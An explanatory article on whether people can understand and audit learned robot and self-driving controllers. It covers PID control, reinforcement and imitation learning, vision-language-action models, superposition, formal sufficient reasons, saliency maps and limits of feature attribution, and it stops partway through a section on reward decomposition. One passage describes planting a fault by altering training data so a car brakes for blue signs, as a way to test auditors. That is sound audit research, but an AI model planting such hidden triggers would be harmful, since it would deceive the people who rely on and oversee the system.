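# Can people understand and audit learned robot controllers?

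## What is a learned controller, and what would it mean to understand one?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Thermostats, cruise control and the software that steers a robot arm towards a cup are all controllers. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote controllers by hand as formulas or rules, but many robots and some cars now run on learned controllers. A learned controller is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program fits to recorded examples or to the results of trial and error. Nobody writes down the reasons for the controller's actions during training, so operators, engineers and accident investigators have to recover them some other way, if they can.

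### A controller that people can read

The proportional-integral-derivative law, or PID, is the standard hand-written controller. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a 2002 survey by Desborough and Miller of over eleven thousand controllers in the refining, chemicals and paper industries: 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID feedback. The law starts from the error e, the gap between the value one wants and the value one measures, and computes a command u:

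u = kp · e + ki · ∫ e dt + kd · de/dt

The gains kp, ki and kd are fixed numbers that the engineer chooses. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the accumulated error, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing.

A car has a target speed of 20 metres per second, and its throttle u ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Åström and Murray use kp = 0.5 and ki = 0.1 in a cruise-control simulation; this example adds kd = 0.2 for illustration. The car is doing 19 m/s, so e = 1. Over the past few seconds the shortfall has added up to 2, and e is now shrinking by 0.5 m/s every second. The throttle is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.6. An engineer can fully explain this setting from the three terms. The controller applies 0.5 because the car is slow now, adds 0.2 because it has been slow for a while, and subtracts 0.1 because it is already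 catching up.

Engineers can also trace faults to terms in the same sum. In the textbook's simulation, the car meets a hill so steep that the throttle reaches its limit. The car is still too slow, so the integral keeps growing. Twenty seconds after the hill begins, the car is back at its target speed, but the integral is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots the target, and its speed takes another fifteen seconds to settle. Engineers call this integral windup. They correct it by adding a feedback path that reduces the integral while the throttle is at its limit, which removes the large overshoot.

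Even this readable formula isn't enough to predict how the whole system will behave. In one example, Åström and Murray show that raising kp from 1 to 5 cuts the lasting error from 0.5 to 0.17 but makes the response oscillate more. At kp = 8 the system becomes unstable. Nobody could work out that value from the formula for u alone, because it also depends on the physics of the system being controlled.

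### From formula to policy

Robotics researchers use the word policy for any rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) formally defines a deterministic policy as one that assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, and a stochastic policy as one that assigns a probability to each action in a given state, π(a | s). The state is the full situation, but a robot's sensors usually provide only a partial view of it, called the observation. The PID law is also a policy, with three adjustable numbers and a running total for memory. RT-1, an early general-purpose robot policy, had 35 million adjustable numbers, or weights, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports 3 to 7 billion for most recent models that combine vision, language and action. An engineer can say what the PID gain kp is for,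 but nobody can say what a typical weight in these models is for.

In reinforcement learning the engineer writes a reward and leaves the behaviour to training. The robot acts, often in simulation, and after each action a reward function returns a number: say +1 for progress along the lane and −100 for a collision. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that the total reward over time goes up. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, works through an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step it nudges the estimate towards what has just happened:

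Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ the next state, γ a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards, and α the size of the nudge. If the old estimate is 2, the reward 1, the best estimate in the next state 3, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 2.17. After many nudges, the policy picks whichever action has the highest Q. Q-learning stores an estimate of how well each action should turn out, but not the reasons for it. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) gives proximal policy optimization as a widely used example.

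In imitation learning, people drive a car or guide a robot arm while a computer records each observation together with the action the person took. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded action. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the idea from ALVINN, an early neural network that turned road images into steering commands, to PilotNet, which learned from human demonstrations to steer on real roads. They also point out that at a junction the same camera image fits a left turn, a right turn and going straight on, so the policy needs the intended route as an extra input. They describe a second failure, in which a car that drifts slightly off the path a human would have taken meets situations that are rare in the recordings, makes a bigger error, and drifts further.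 The recordings also show what the driver did but not why, which is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation. Kadam and Parsa note that policies trained on long histories of observations can come to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network trained on images and text from the web, then trained further to output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires visual observations and a language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands, which excludes models that only choose among pre-built skills. The policy is written π(A | o), where o contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and A is a chunk of several future actions. RT-2, the model that introduced the term, expressed actions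 as text tokens, the word-pieces that language models output; the later π0 generates up to 50 actions per second. Some VLAs also write text before they move. Embodied chain-of-thought trains the model to write out a plan, a subtask, the next motion and the positions of objects, and Kadam and Parsa report that it raised the absolute success rate of OpenVLA, an open model, by 28% without extra robot data. Experiments are needed to determine whether this text, which looks like an explanation of the robot's movements, actually influences them.

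### The layers of a driving system

Self-driving cars are a good example of what changes when a learned system controls a whole machine. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a pipeline. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates how fast they move. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a safe and comfortable path, and low-level control, which can be a PID law, converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. A builder may add a rule-based backup, a short piece of hand-written code that overrides the plan when, for instance, a collision looks imminent.

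Each layer passes the next one something that a person can inspect: a box around a cyclist, a forecast path, a planned line. If the car hits the cyclist, the engineer can look for the first layer whose output was wrong. But Guan and colleagues point out that engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that the simplified scene passed to the planner has lost information from the sensors. Hand-written rules also can't cover every case, because traffic produces more odd situations than anyone can list.

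End-to-end learning trains the whole chain as one function. Training passes the error at the output, such as the gap between the network's path and a human driver's, back through every stage and adjusts all the stages together. In the narrowest version, one network maps camera images to steering with no named stage in between. But Guan and colleagues warn that the term has become overloaded, since many systems called end-to-end keep intermediate structure and some also keep safety filters. UniAD, an influential research design, keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction as recognisable parts of one network and trains them to serve the planner. According to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), modular designs of this sort ease the interpretability problem. Engineers can inspect their intermediate outputs, such as a box around a cyclist, but a jointly trained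 network can also carry information to the planner that none of those outputs contains. A correct box is therefore weak evidence that the planner used it.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the clearest commercial example of a learned controller as of 2026. According to an outside account by Nebot and Berrio Perez of the University of Sydney, version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network that handles everything from camera input to actuation. They say such networks are commonly trained first to imitate good human driving, then with reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases. The driver enters a destination and supervises, ready to take over immediately. Waymo's robotaxis operate without a supervising driver, but they stay within a bounded service area and combine cameras with lidar and radar.

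### Who needs to understand what

Suppose one of these cars brakes hard although the lane ahead is clear.

The operator, the person who supervises the car and can take over, has a second or two to act and no access to the software. They need to predict whether the car will do the same thing again and decide whether to intervene. Psychologists call a person's working idea of how a machine behaves, and why, a mental model. The operator's mental model can be crude about the network as long as it lets them correctly predict what the car will do.

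The engineer has more time and far more material, including the weights, the training data and the logs of other cars. The engineer has to find the fault that caused the braking, which may be in the recordings, the reward or the network, and fix it without causing another elsewhere.

An investigator arrives after a lorry has run into the back of the braking car, and has to reconstruct that one event from whatever data the car happened to store. The fleet's average behaviour is little help, because the investigator has to establish what made this car brake at that moment and whether it would still have braked had one circumstance been different. An audit is a check, by someone other than the builder, of whether a controller meets stated requirements, and whoever carries it out needs some of the engineer's access and much of the investigator's distrust.

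Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: a whole policy, one sequence of events, or a single action. These categories match the three jobs only roughly, but they help explain why a good answer for one person can be useless to another. For example, a twenty-page decision tree may be very useful to an engineer but useless to a driver who has two seconds to read it.

### Readable controllers and accounts of unreadable ones

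There are two broad ways to help these people understand a controller. One is to build an interpretable controller, such as a PID controller, whose form a person can read and follow. The other is to leave the trained network as it is and explain its behaviour afterwards with a separate method. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, treating interpretability as a property of the model and explainability as an operation that comes afterwards.

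The distinction can be hard to see in practice, as with distillation, in which a researcher trains a simple model, often a decision tree, to copy a complex network. Saulières classifies the resulting trees as interpretable policies, along with policies that were readable from the start. But a tree's branches are the reasons for the robot's actions only if the tree controls the robot. If the network still does, the tree is a description of the network and may be wrong in the situation that led to a crash.

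The word "explanation" needs care because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a car brakes and its display gives "pedestrian near the kerb" as the reason. This is plausible because there was a pedestrian, and careful drivers slow down for pedestrians. It is faithful only if the pedestrian caused the braking. If the shadow of a bridge would have set off the brakes even with the pavement empty, the display is wrong.

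Researchers test whether an explanation is clear by asking people, and whether it is faithful by changing the policy's input. Greydanus and colleagues made videos with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a game-playing policy, and surveyed 31 students on whether these helped. In the faithfulness test that Cheng and colleagues describe, researchers remove the features or moments that the explanation marks as critical and check that performance falls substantially. They then remove the ones it marks as unimportant and check that performance barely changes. A clear but false explanation could do well in a survey and fail this removal test. However, the removal test measures overall performance, so it does not directly show an investigator what caused a particular action.

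### Three tests of understanding

It is easy to feel that you understand a machine, so it helps to decide in advance what someone who understands a controller should be able to do. People disagree about whether a regulator should require any such understanding before a machine goes on the road, but the tests for it are simple to state.

One test of understanding is whether a person can predict the controller's behaviour. The experimenter describes a new situation, the person predicts the action, and then the controller runs. For the cruise control above, an error of 2 with no history and no trend gives a throttle of exactly 1. With a learned driver, the test is easy to pass without understanding the controller, since anyone who expects sensible driving will correctly guess that it brakes at a red light. The test is informative only when the controller does something a sensible driver would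 not.

A harder test is to predict the effect of a change. Doubling kp in the worked example raises the sum from 0.6 to 1.1, which is more than full throttle. With a learned controller, one can change the scene, the weights, or the network's internal activity while it runs. In a counterfactual test, someone changes one thing in the scene, such as deleting the pedestrian from the camera image, and checks whether the car still brakes. The result bears directly on faithfulness, because anyone who says the pedestrian caused the braking is also predicting what the car would do without one.

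The last test is whether engineers can find a fault. A researcher can plant one, for instance by altering the training data so that the car brakes for blue signs, then give the controller and its explanations to engineers who do not know about the change and count how many find the fault. The researcher knows what the fault is and can check the engineers' answers, but may have chosen, knowingly or not, a fault of the kind that the explanation method is good at exposing. Engineers looking for real faults have no known answer to check against, and may not know whether a fault is in the data, the reward or the network, or whether there is only one.

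## Why are the weights of a learned controller hard to read?

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine-learning systems. A company or a state may keep a system secret, the people it affects may lack the expertise to read it, or it may be so large and work so differently from human reasoning that even experts with full access can't follow it. A court order can deal with secrecy, and an investigator can hire experts, but the third kind of opacity remains. Experts investigating a crash still can't look up why the car braked, even if they have every weight of its controller.

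The weights are hard to read partly because there are so many of them. At one weight per second, reading all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model would take about 220 years. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls it intractable to explain each parameter and scale that up to a whole network. The weights are also hard to read because a single one, such as −0.037, means nothing by itself. A national telephone directory is also too long to read through, but anyone can use it because each entry has a meaning of its own.

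### Features and neurons do not match up

A network computes layers of intermediate numbers between its input and output. Each number comes from a neuron, which multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds them up and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero. If one neuron became active only for pedestrians, an engineer could follow the weights leading from it and see how pedestrians affect the throttle. Researchers call a property such as "pedestrian" or "wet road" a feature.

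Some neurons match a single feature, but many don't. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes one neuron in an image-text model as responding to circles and squares, and also to pink and red. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small pilot on 100 randomly chosen neurons in a vision network, in which an automated evaluation counted only 28% as successfully interpreted.

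The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

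The pentagon's coordinates show why the individual numbers are hard to read. If the features are labelled A to E in order around the corners, A is the direction (1, 0), B is (0.31, 0.95), C is (−0.81, 0.59), and D and E mirror C and B. The first number changes whenever any of the five features is present, so it has no single meaning. Feature B is spread over both numbers, so neither number represents B alone. A weight that multiplies the first number in the next layer affects how the network handles all five features.

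To recover a feature, the next layer measures how far the stored point lies in that feature's direction. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A threshold can remove the false readings. But if A and C are both present, the reading is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for B, which is absent. Sharing therefore works only when features rarely occur together. Larger layers can store far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

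*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing directions, while frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner ones. A child running out from behind a parked van is both rare and safety-critical, so the theory doesn't settle how a driving network would store it.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition as a hypothesis. Superposition would produce neurons with mixed meanings, but finding such neurons doesn't prove it. Researchers have nonetheless built tools on the idea, notably sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the features that share neurons.

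### Commands without names

A language model at least outputs words, whereas a robot arm's controller might output seven numbers: three for the movement of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. No single word describes moving the hand 12 millimetres forward and 4 to the left while turning the wrist by two degrees. Words such as "reach" and "hesitate" describe long sequences of commands, and each word fits many different sequences.

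Continuous outputs also make it less clear what an explanation should explain. Braking can be treated as a yes-or-no action, but an investigator who wants to know why the steering angle was 3.1 degrees must decide whether 3.0 would have counted as the same action. The answer may depend on that choice. A PID controller has continuous outputs too, but its three terms add up to the exact output value.

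There is some evidence that neurons inside a robot model are still associated with words, even though the model's final output consists only of action tokens. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) took ten neurons from each layer of the VLA π0 and listed the thirty text tokens that each neuron most strongly promotes. They counted a neuron as interpretable if at least four of the thirty tokens followed a common pattern. Interpretable neurons were about as common after robot training as before it. However, four out of thirty is a lenient standard, and the concepts could be leftovers from the earlier training on images and text. As Häon and colleagues acknowledge, the token lists do not prove that a concept affects the robot's movements, which only an intervention can show.

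### Three thousand decisions a minute

A policy that runs at 50 steps a second makes 3,000 decisions a minute. If an operator needed ten seconds to read the explanation of each one, reviewing a minute of driving would take more than eight hours. Policies that produce actions in chunks run the network less often, but with 25 actions to a chunk there are still 120 runs a minute, far too many to read while the machine is moving.

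Cruise control may update as often as a learned controller, but it is still easy to understand because one short formula covers every step. With a learned controller, someone has to choose which steps to explain, and the step at which the car brakes may be the wrong one. The car may have braked because it had drifted towards the kerb over the previous two seconds, through a hundred small steering commands that each looked harmless.

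### The smallest sufficient reason

Suppose the investigator gives up on reading the weights and asks only for a short list of facts about the scene that guaranteed the braking. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose present values guarantee the same output, whatever values the other inputs take.

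Take a car with four sensors that each give 1 or 0. P is 1 if the camera detects a pedestrian, L if the lidar detects an obstacle, R if the radar does, and W if the road is wet. The car brakes if P is 1, or if L and R are both 1. The same rule can take the form of a weighted sum, with braking whenever

2P + L + R + 0·W ≥ 2

All four sensors now give 1, and the car brakes. P alone is a sufficient reason, because when P is 1, the car brakes for all eight combinations of the other three sensors' values. L and R together are also a sufficient reason, and neither can be dropped, since L alone gives a sum of only 1 when P and R are 0. The smallest sufficient reason is {P}.

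This car would still brake if the pedestrian were deleted from the camera image, because the lidar and radar would be enough to trigger braking. A counterfactual test that changes only the camera image would therefore suggest that the pedestrian didn't matter. To prevent the braking, one has to change the camera image and either the lidar or the radar reading.

Four yes-or-no sensors have 16 possible combinations of readings, which fit on a page, but forty have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. To confirm that the readings of five of the forty sensors were enough to make the car brake, a computer has to try every combination of the other 35. There are about 34 billion of these, which take nine and a half hours to try if the computer runs the controller a million times a second. There are also 658,008 ways to choose the five sensors. The check usually ends early for a wrong choice, at the first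 combination in which the car doesn't brake, but a correct choice has to be tested on every combination. A camera image has far more possible values than forty yes-or-no sensors.

### How the difficulty depends on the controller

Some methods can avoid trying every combination, and how much they help depends on the form of the controller. For a weighted sum, one can rank the sensors by how much each contributes to the decision, then add them up, starting with the largest, until the result is settled. In the example, P comes first and contributes 2, which already reaches the threshold. With forty sensors, this would take at most forty steps.

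Barceló and colleagues compared linear models, decision diagrams and neural networks. Linear models are weighted sums like this one. Decision diagrams are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, and include decision trees. The neurons in the neural networks replace negative sums with zero. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows only as a fixed power of the model's size. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed answer is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For coNP-complete problems, a counterexample is quick to check instead, and #P-complete is the counterpart for counting problems. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is believed to stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

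| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations give "brake"? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

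The first row follows from two nested searches. The outer search is for a set of sensors, and the inner one is through all the values of the sensors left out. Both are easy for a weighted sum and hard for a neural network, while for a decision diagram only the outer search is hard. The smallest reason can therefore be hard to find even in a decision tree, the standard example of a readable model. The path that a person follows down the tree is a sufficient reason, but a much shorter one may exist.

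Much of the difficulty comes from inputs that interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) examines networks that process each input separately and add up the results. In these networks, finding the smallest set of inputs that explains an output takes a number of checks proportional to the number of inputs. If small groups of inputs can interact, it takes exponentially many checks in the worst case, under standard assumptions. Such interactions are common in driving. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb matters more when the car is fast and the road is wet.

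These results assume yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an exact guarantee and the worst possible network. The hardness proofs rely on a network's ability to imitate any logical formula, including formulas that encode very hard puzzles. Training on driving data may never produce such a network. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation, and do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability.

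An investigator also rarely needs the smallest reason. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) describe a simple way to find a reason that cannot be shortened. The method starts with all the inputs fixed, frees them one at a time, and fixes an input again if freeing it allows the action to change. Forty sensors take forty checks, though each check of a neural network can be slow. In the braking example, freeing P first gives {L, R}, and freeing L first gives {P}, so two honest investigators could report different reasons for the same event.

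Bassan and colleagues extend the definition to a sequence of decisions. The direct method joins one copy of the network per step, so half a second at 50 steps a second needs 25 copies, and the checking time can grow exponentially. They reduce the computation by using knowledge of how one state leads to the next. For example, if a sensor cannot change between two steps, fixing it once may explain both actions. They report computing both irreducible and smallest reasons efficiently on two navigation tasks, one on an abstract grid and one for a robot. This is good evidence that some trained controllers are easier to explain than the worst case, although both tasks are far simpler than driving from camera images.

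Asking for a weaker guarantee, such as "the car would almost always have braked", doesn't necessarily make the search easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that finding an irreducible reason with a probabilistic guarantee is NP-hard even for decision trees, where finding one with a strict guarantee is fast.

### Why a simpler account must be wrong somewhere

One could instead distil the whole controller into a simpler model and study that. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. The paper proves that if the simpler model's complexity is lower than the controller's by more than a fixed constant, the two give different outputs on at least one input.

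If g matched f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

In the braking example, someone might simplify the rule to "brake if the camera detects a pedestrian". This is right in 14 of the 16 combinations. It is wrong in the other two, when the lidar and radar both detect an obstacle but the camera detects no pedestrian, on a wet or a dry road. The obstacle could be an overturned lorry, which would make the error serious. With other sensors, the two combinations might never occur on a real road, and the error would be harmless. Rao's theorem guarantees that a disagreement exists, but gives no information about where it is or how often it would come up.

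A large weight file also does not prove that a controller is complex in Rao's sense. A much shorter program may compute exactly what seven billion weights compute, and no general method can find the length of the shortest program. A short program may be very hard for a person to read, so K is an imperfect measure of interpretability.

The theorem applies to stand-ins that have to be right for every input, but an engineer who suspects that the car brakes for the shadows of bridges doesn't need one. A short account of how the car behaves on dry, empty roads with bridges could be exactly right for those roads, even if it were useless in traffic. Other impossibility results apply to methods that score how much each input contributed to a single action.

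## What do explanations made after training show?

Most methods for explaining a controller after training either change its input and compare the outputs, or record its behaviour and select parts of it. Researchers developed the best-known methods between about 2017 and 2020, mostly on video games, where they could rerun a policy as often as they liked. Later work has mostly tested the limits of these methods or used them more carefully.

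### Saliency maps

To make a saliency map, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small round patch of the current frame and run the network again. If I is the frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

The saliency of the patch is half the squared distance between the network's outputs for the two frames:

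S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π is the network's raw scores for the possible actions. Suppose a car's network scores braking at 2.0 and carrying on at 0.5. Blurring the pedestrian changes the scores to 0.4 and 1.1, so S = ½ (1.6² + 0.6²) = 1.46. Blurring a patch of sky changes only the second score, to 0.6, so S = 0.005. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a patch at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network for an 80 × 80 frame.

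One of the researchers' agents beat the computer opponent at Pong over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the researchers had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But while the agent lined up the shot, the map marked its own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game was fully predictable.

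They also checked the method against a known answer. They trained some agents on frames with extra pixels that encoded an expert's most likely move, and control agents on frames where these pixels were random. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart from their play, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games.

The squared distance also grows when a change in the scene affects actions other than the one chosen. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Stockfish, a strong chess program, which moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen changes the value of every move, so the older maps mark the queen, although it plays no part in the trap.

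Their method, SARFA, needs only the program's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each action. It converts them into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q

It then removes a feature and measures Δp, the fall in the share of the chosen action. To check whether the removal also rearranged the other actions, it computes their shares among themselves before and after, and measures the difference D between the two sets (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changed). The saliency combines the two measurements so that it is low if either Δp or K is low:

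K = 1 / (1 + D),  S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose a car values braking at 2, steering around the pedestrian at 1 and carrying on at 0, so that braking has a share of 0.67. Removing the pedestrian lowers the value of braking to 0 and its share to 0.21. The other two values stay the same, so K = 1 and the pedestrian's saliency is 0.62. A change that lowers all three values equally has a saliency of 0. Removing a van from the next lane instead raises the value of steering to 3, which lowers the share of braking to 0.26 and gives the van a saliency of 0.55. With K = 1, the van's saliency would have been 0.58. K is meant to reduce the saliency of features that affect other actions, but an investigator who asks why the car braked instead of steering around the pedestrian needs to know about the van.

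Puri and colleagues compared maps from SARFA and earlier methods with the pieces that three chess experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the experts' choices better, and they helped players solve puzzles. This is good evidence that SARFA's maps are plausible, but they may not show how a chess program chose its move, because the program could find the right move in a way that no expert would recognise.

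### Testing claims drawn from the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents based on saliency maps. Forty of these claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 were accompanied by any further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims in versions of Atari games that let them reposition any object. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that strong agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the maps are bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel when they shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the region faded when the tunnel moved left and grew brighter when it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including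 the ball and paddle, did not preserve the pattern either.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score over time was almost the same in each case. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they did not show which changes to it would reduce the reward most.

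The last claim was that the Amidar agent attends to nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, however, the enemies' saliency was at most weakly related to their distance, and moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on it.

These results cast more doubt on the claims based on the maps than on the maps themselves. The Breakout map may have accurately shown a policy that responded to bricks in one part of the screen and never learned anything as general as the concept of a tunnel. The tests covered only two games and one training algorithm, so they can't show how often such claims are wrong, but they do show that a claim can seem obvious from a map and still be false.

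Saliency maps can still help researchers decide what to test, and Atrey and colleagues recommend them as an exploratory tool. They ask researchers to state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment could prove the claim wrong. Researchers could test the Pong claim by moving the ball while the agent lines up its shot. This is practical for an engineer with a simulator, but a crash investigator would need the weights, the recorded sensor data and a realistic way to edit the scene.

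*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used saliency maps to make systematic measurements, and found only two earlier studies that had attempted this. One of them, from 2021, reported that the saliency maps of Atari agents became more like human gaze patterns during training, and that this similarity correlated with better play. Measuring many maps leaves less room for subjective interpretation than looking at a few striking frames, but such a correlation can't establish what caused a particular action.

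### Scores that add up

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the present input with a baseline, such as typical training examples or an all-black image. Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the present input in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Both methods are complete, which means the scores add up to the difference between the present output and the baseline output. They are also linear, so if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

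*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods with these two properties can answer some basic questions no better than guessing. For example, a controller might have the car's speed as its only input, with a baseline of two speeds, 30 and 70 km/h, and a current speed of 50 km/h.

| | Braking at 30 | Braking at 50 | Braking at 70 | Baseline average | Score for speed |
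|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Controller B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Completeness requires the two scores to be equal, since each is the current braking minus the baseline average. But if the car speeds up, A brakes harder while B brakes less.

The theorem applies when someone uses only these scores to decide between two ways the model might behave near the current input. Suppose an auditor wants to detect controllers that respond to the shadows of bridges, and the test is guaranteed to catch any such controller with 80% probability. Then the guaranteed probability of clearing a controller that ignores shadows is at most 20%, which is no better than flagging controllers at random 80% of the time.

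This worst-case result assumes that the model can take almost any shape away from the present input, as neural networks can. The scores are correct for a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, such as credit approvals and handwritten digits. They used the scores to predict whether the output would rise or fall with a feature and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the area around the present input did much better on some of the tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests used single pixels as features, so they are only indirect evidence of how a driving network responds to a whole pedestrian.

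The blurring method and SARFA fall outside the theorem because their scores don't add up in this way. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has worked out mathematically when methods of this kind are reliable. They suggest choosing a precise question and running the model many times with slightly different inputs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, over 90% of the time and without false alarms, whether a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%. The example assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. At a hundredth of a second per run, the test would take just over three minutes, which is fast enough for an investigator but far too slow for an operator. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

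Correlated inputs also make attribution less reliable, and they are common in cars, where the camera and the lidar often detect the same pedestrian. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that standard attribution can fail even on extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It got better results by scoring whole groups of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it ranks every pair). The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. If one training run produces a car that relies mostly on its camera and another produces one that relies mostly on its lidar, no single ranking can be correct for both. This hardly matters to an investigator studying one fixed network, but an auditor's findings may stop being true when the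 manufacturer retrains the network.

People can also misread an importance score that correctly describes the network. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. Suppose one sensor measures the distance to the car ahead plus some vibration, and a second sensor measures only the vibration. The network can subtract the second reading from the first to get the distance. The second sensor gets a large score because the network uses it, but its readings contain no information about the car ahead.

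### Language models as narrators

Few people outside the field can interpret a list of attribution scores, so researchers have begun asking language models to turn them into prose. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) covers this approach for policies that balance a pole on a cart and land a simulated spacecraft. The researchers gave each language model the state, the chosen action, a task description and the Integrated Gradients scores, and asked it to explain the action. Human annotators then scored the explanations for soundness (logical consistency) and fidelity (agreement with the attribution scores).

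Step-by-step prompting alone often produced reasoning errors. When larger models repeatedly criticised and rewrote their drafts, soundness rose by 23% and fidelity by 17% on average. For smaller models, further training on good explanations raised soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52%.

The definition of fidelity is weak because it measures a text's faithfulness against Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem. A text could be rated fully faithful for accurately describing scores that are misleading about the policy. Giving the language model only a record of the policy's behaviour doesn't easily solve this problem. Belouadah and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues in which language models struggled to work out an agent's decision-making from its past actions.

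### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition explains a choice by the outcomes that the policy's own estimates predict. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes how designers split the reward into named types before training. The total reward is the sum over these types, and so is the estimate of future reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

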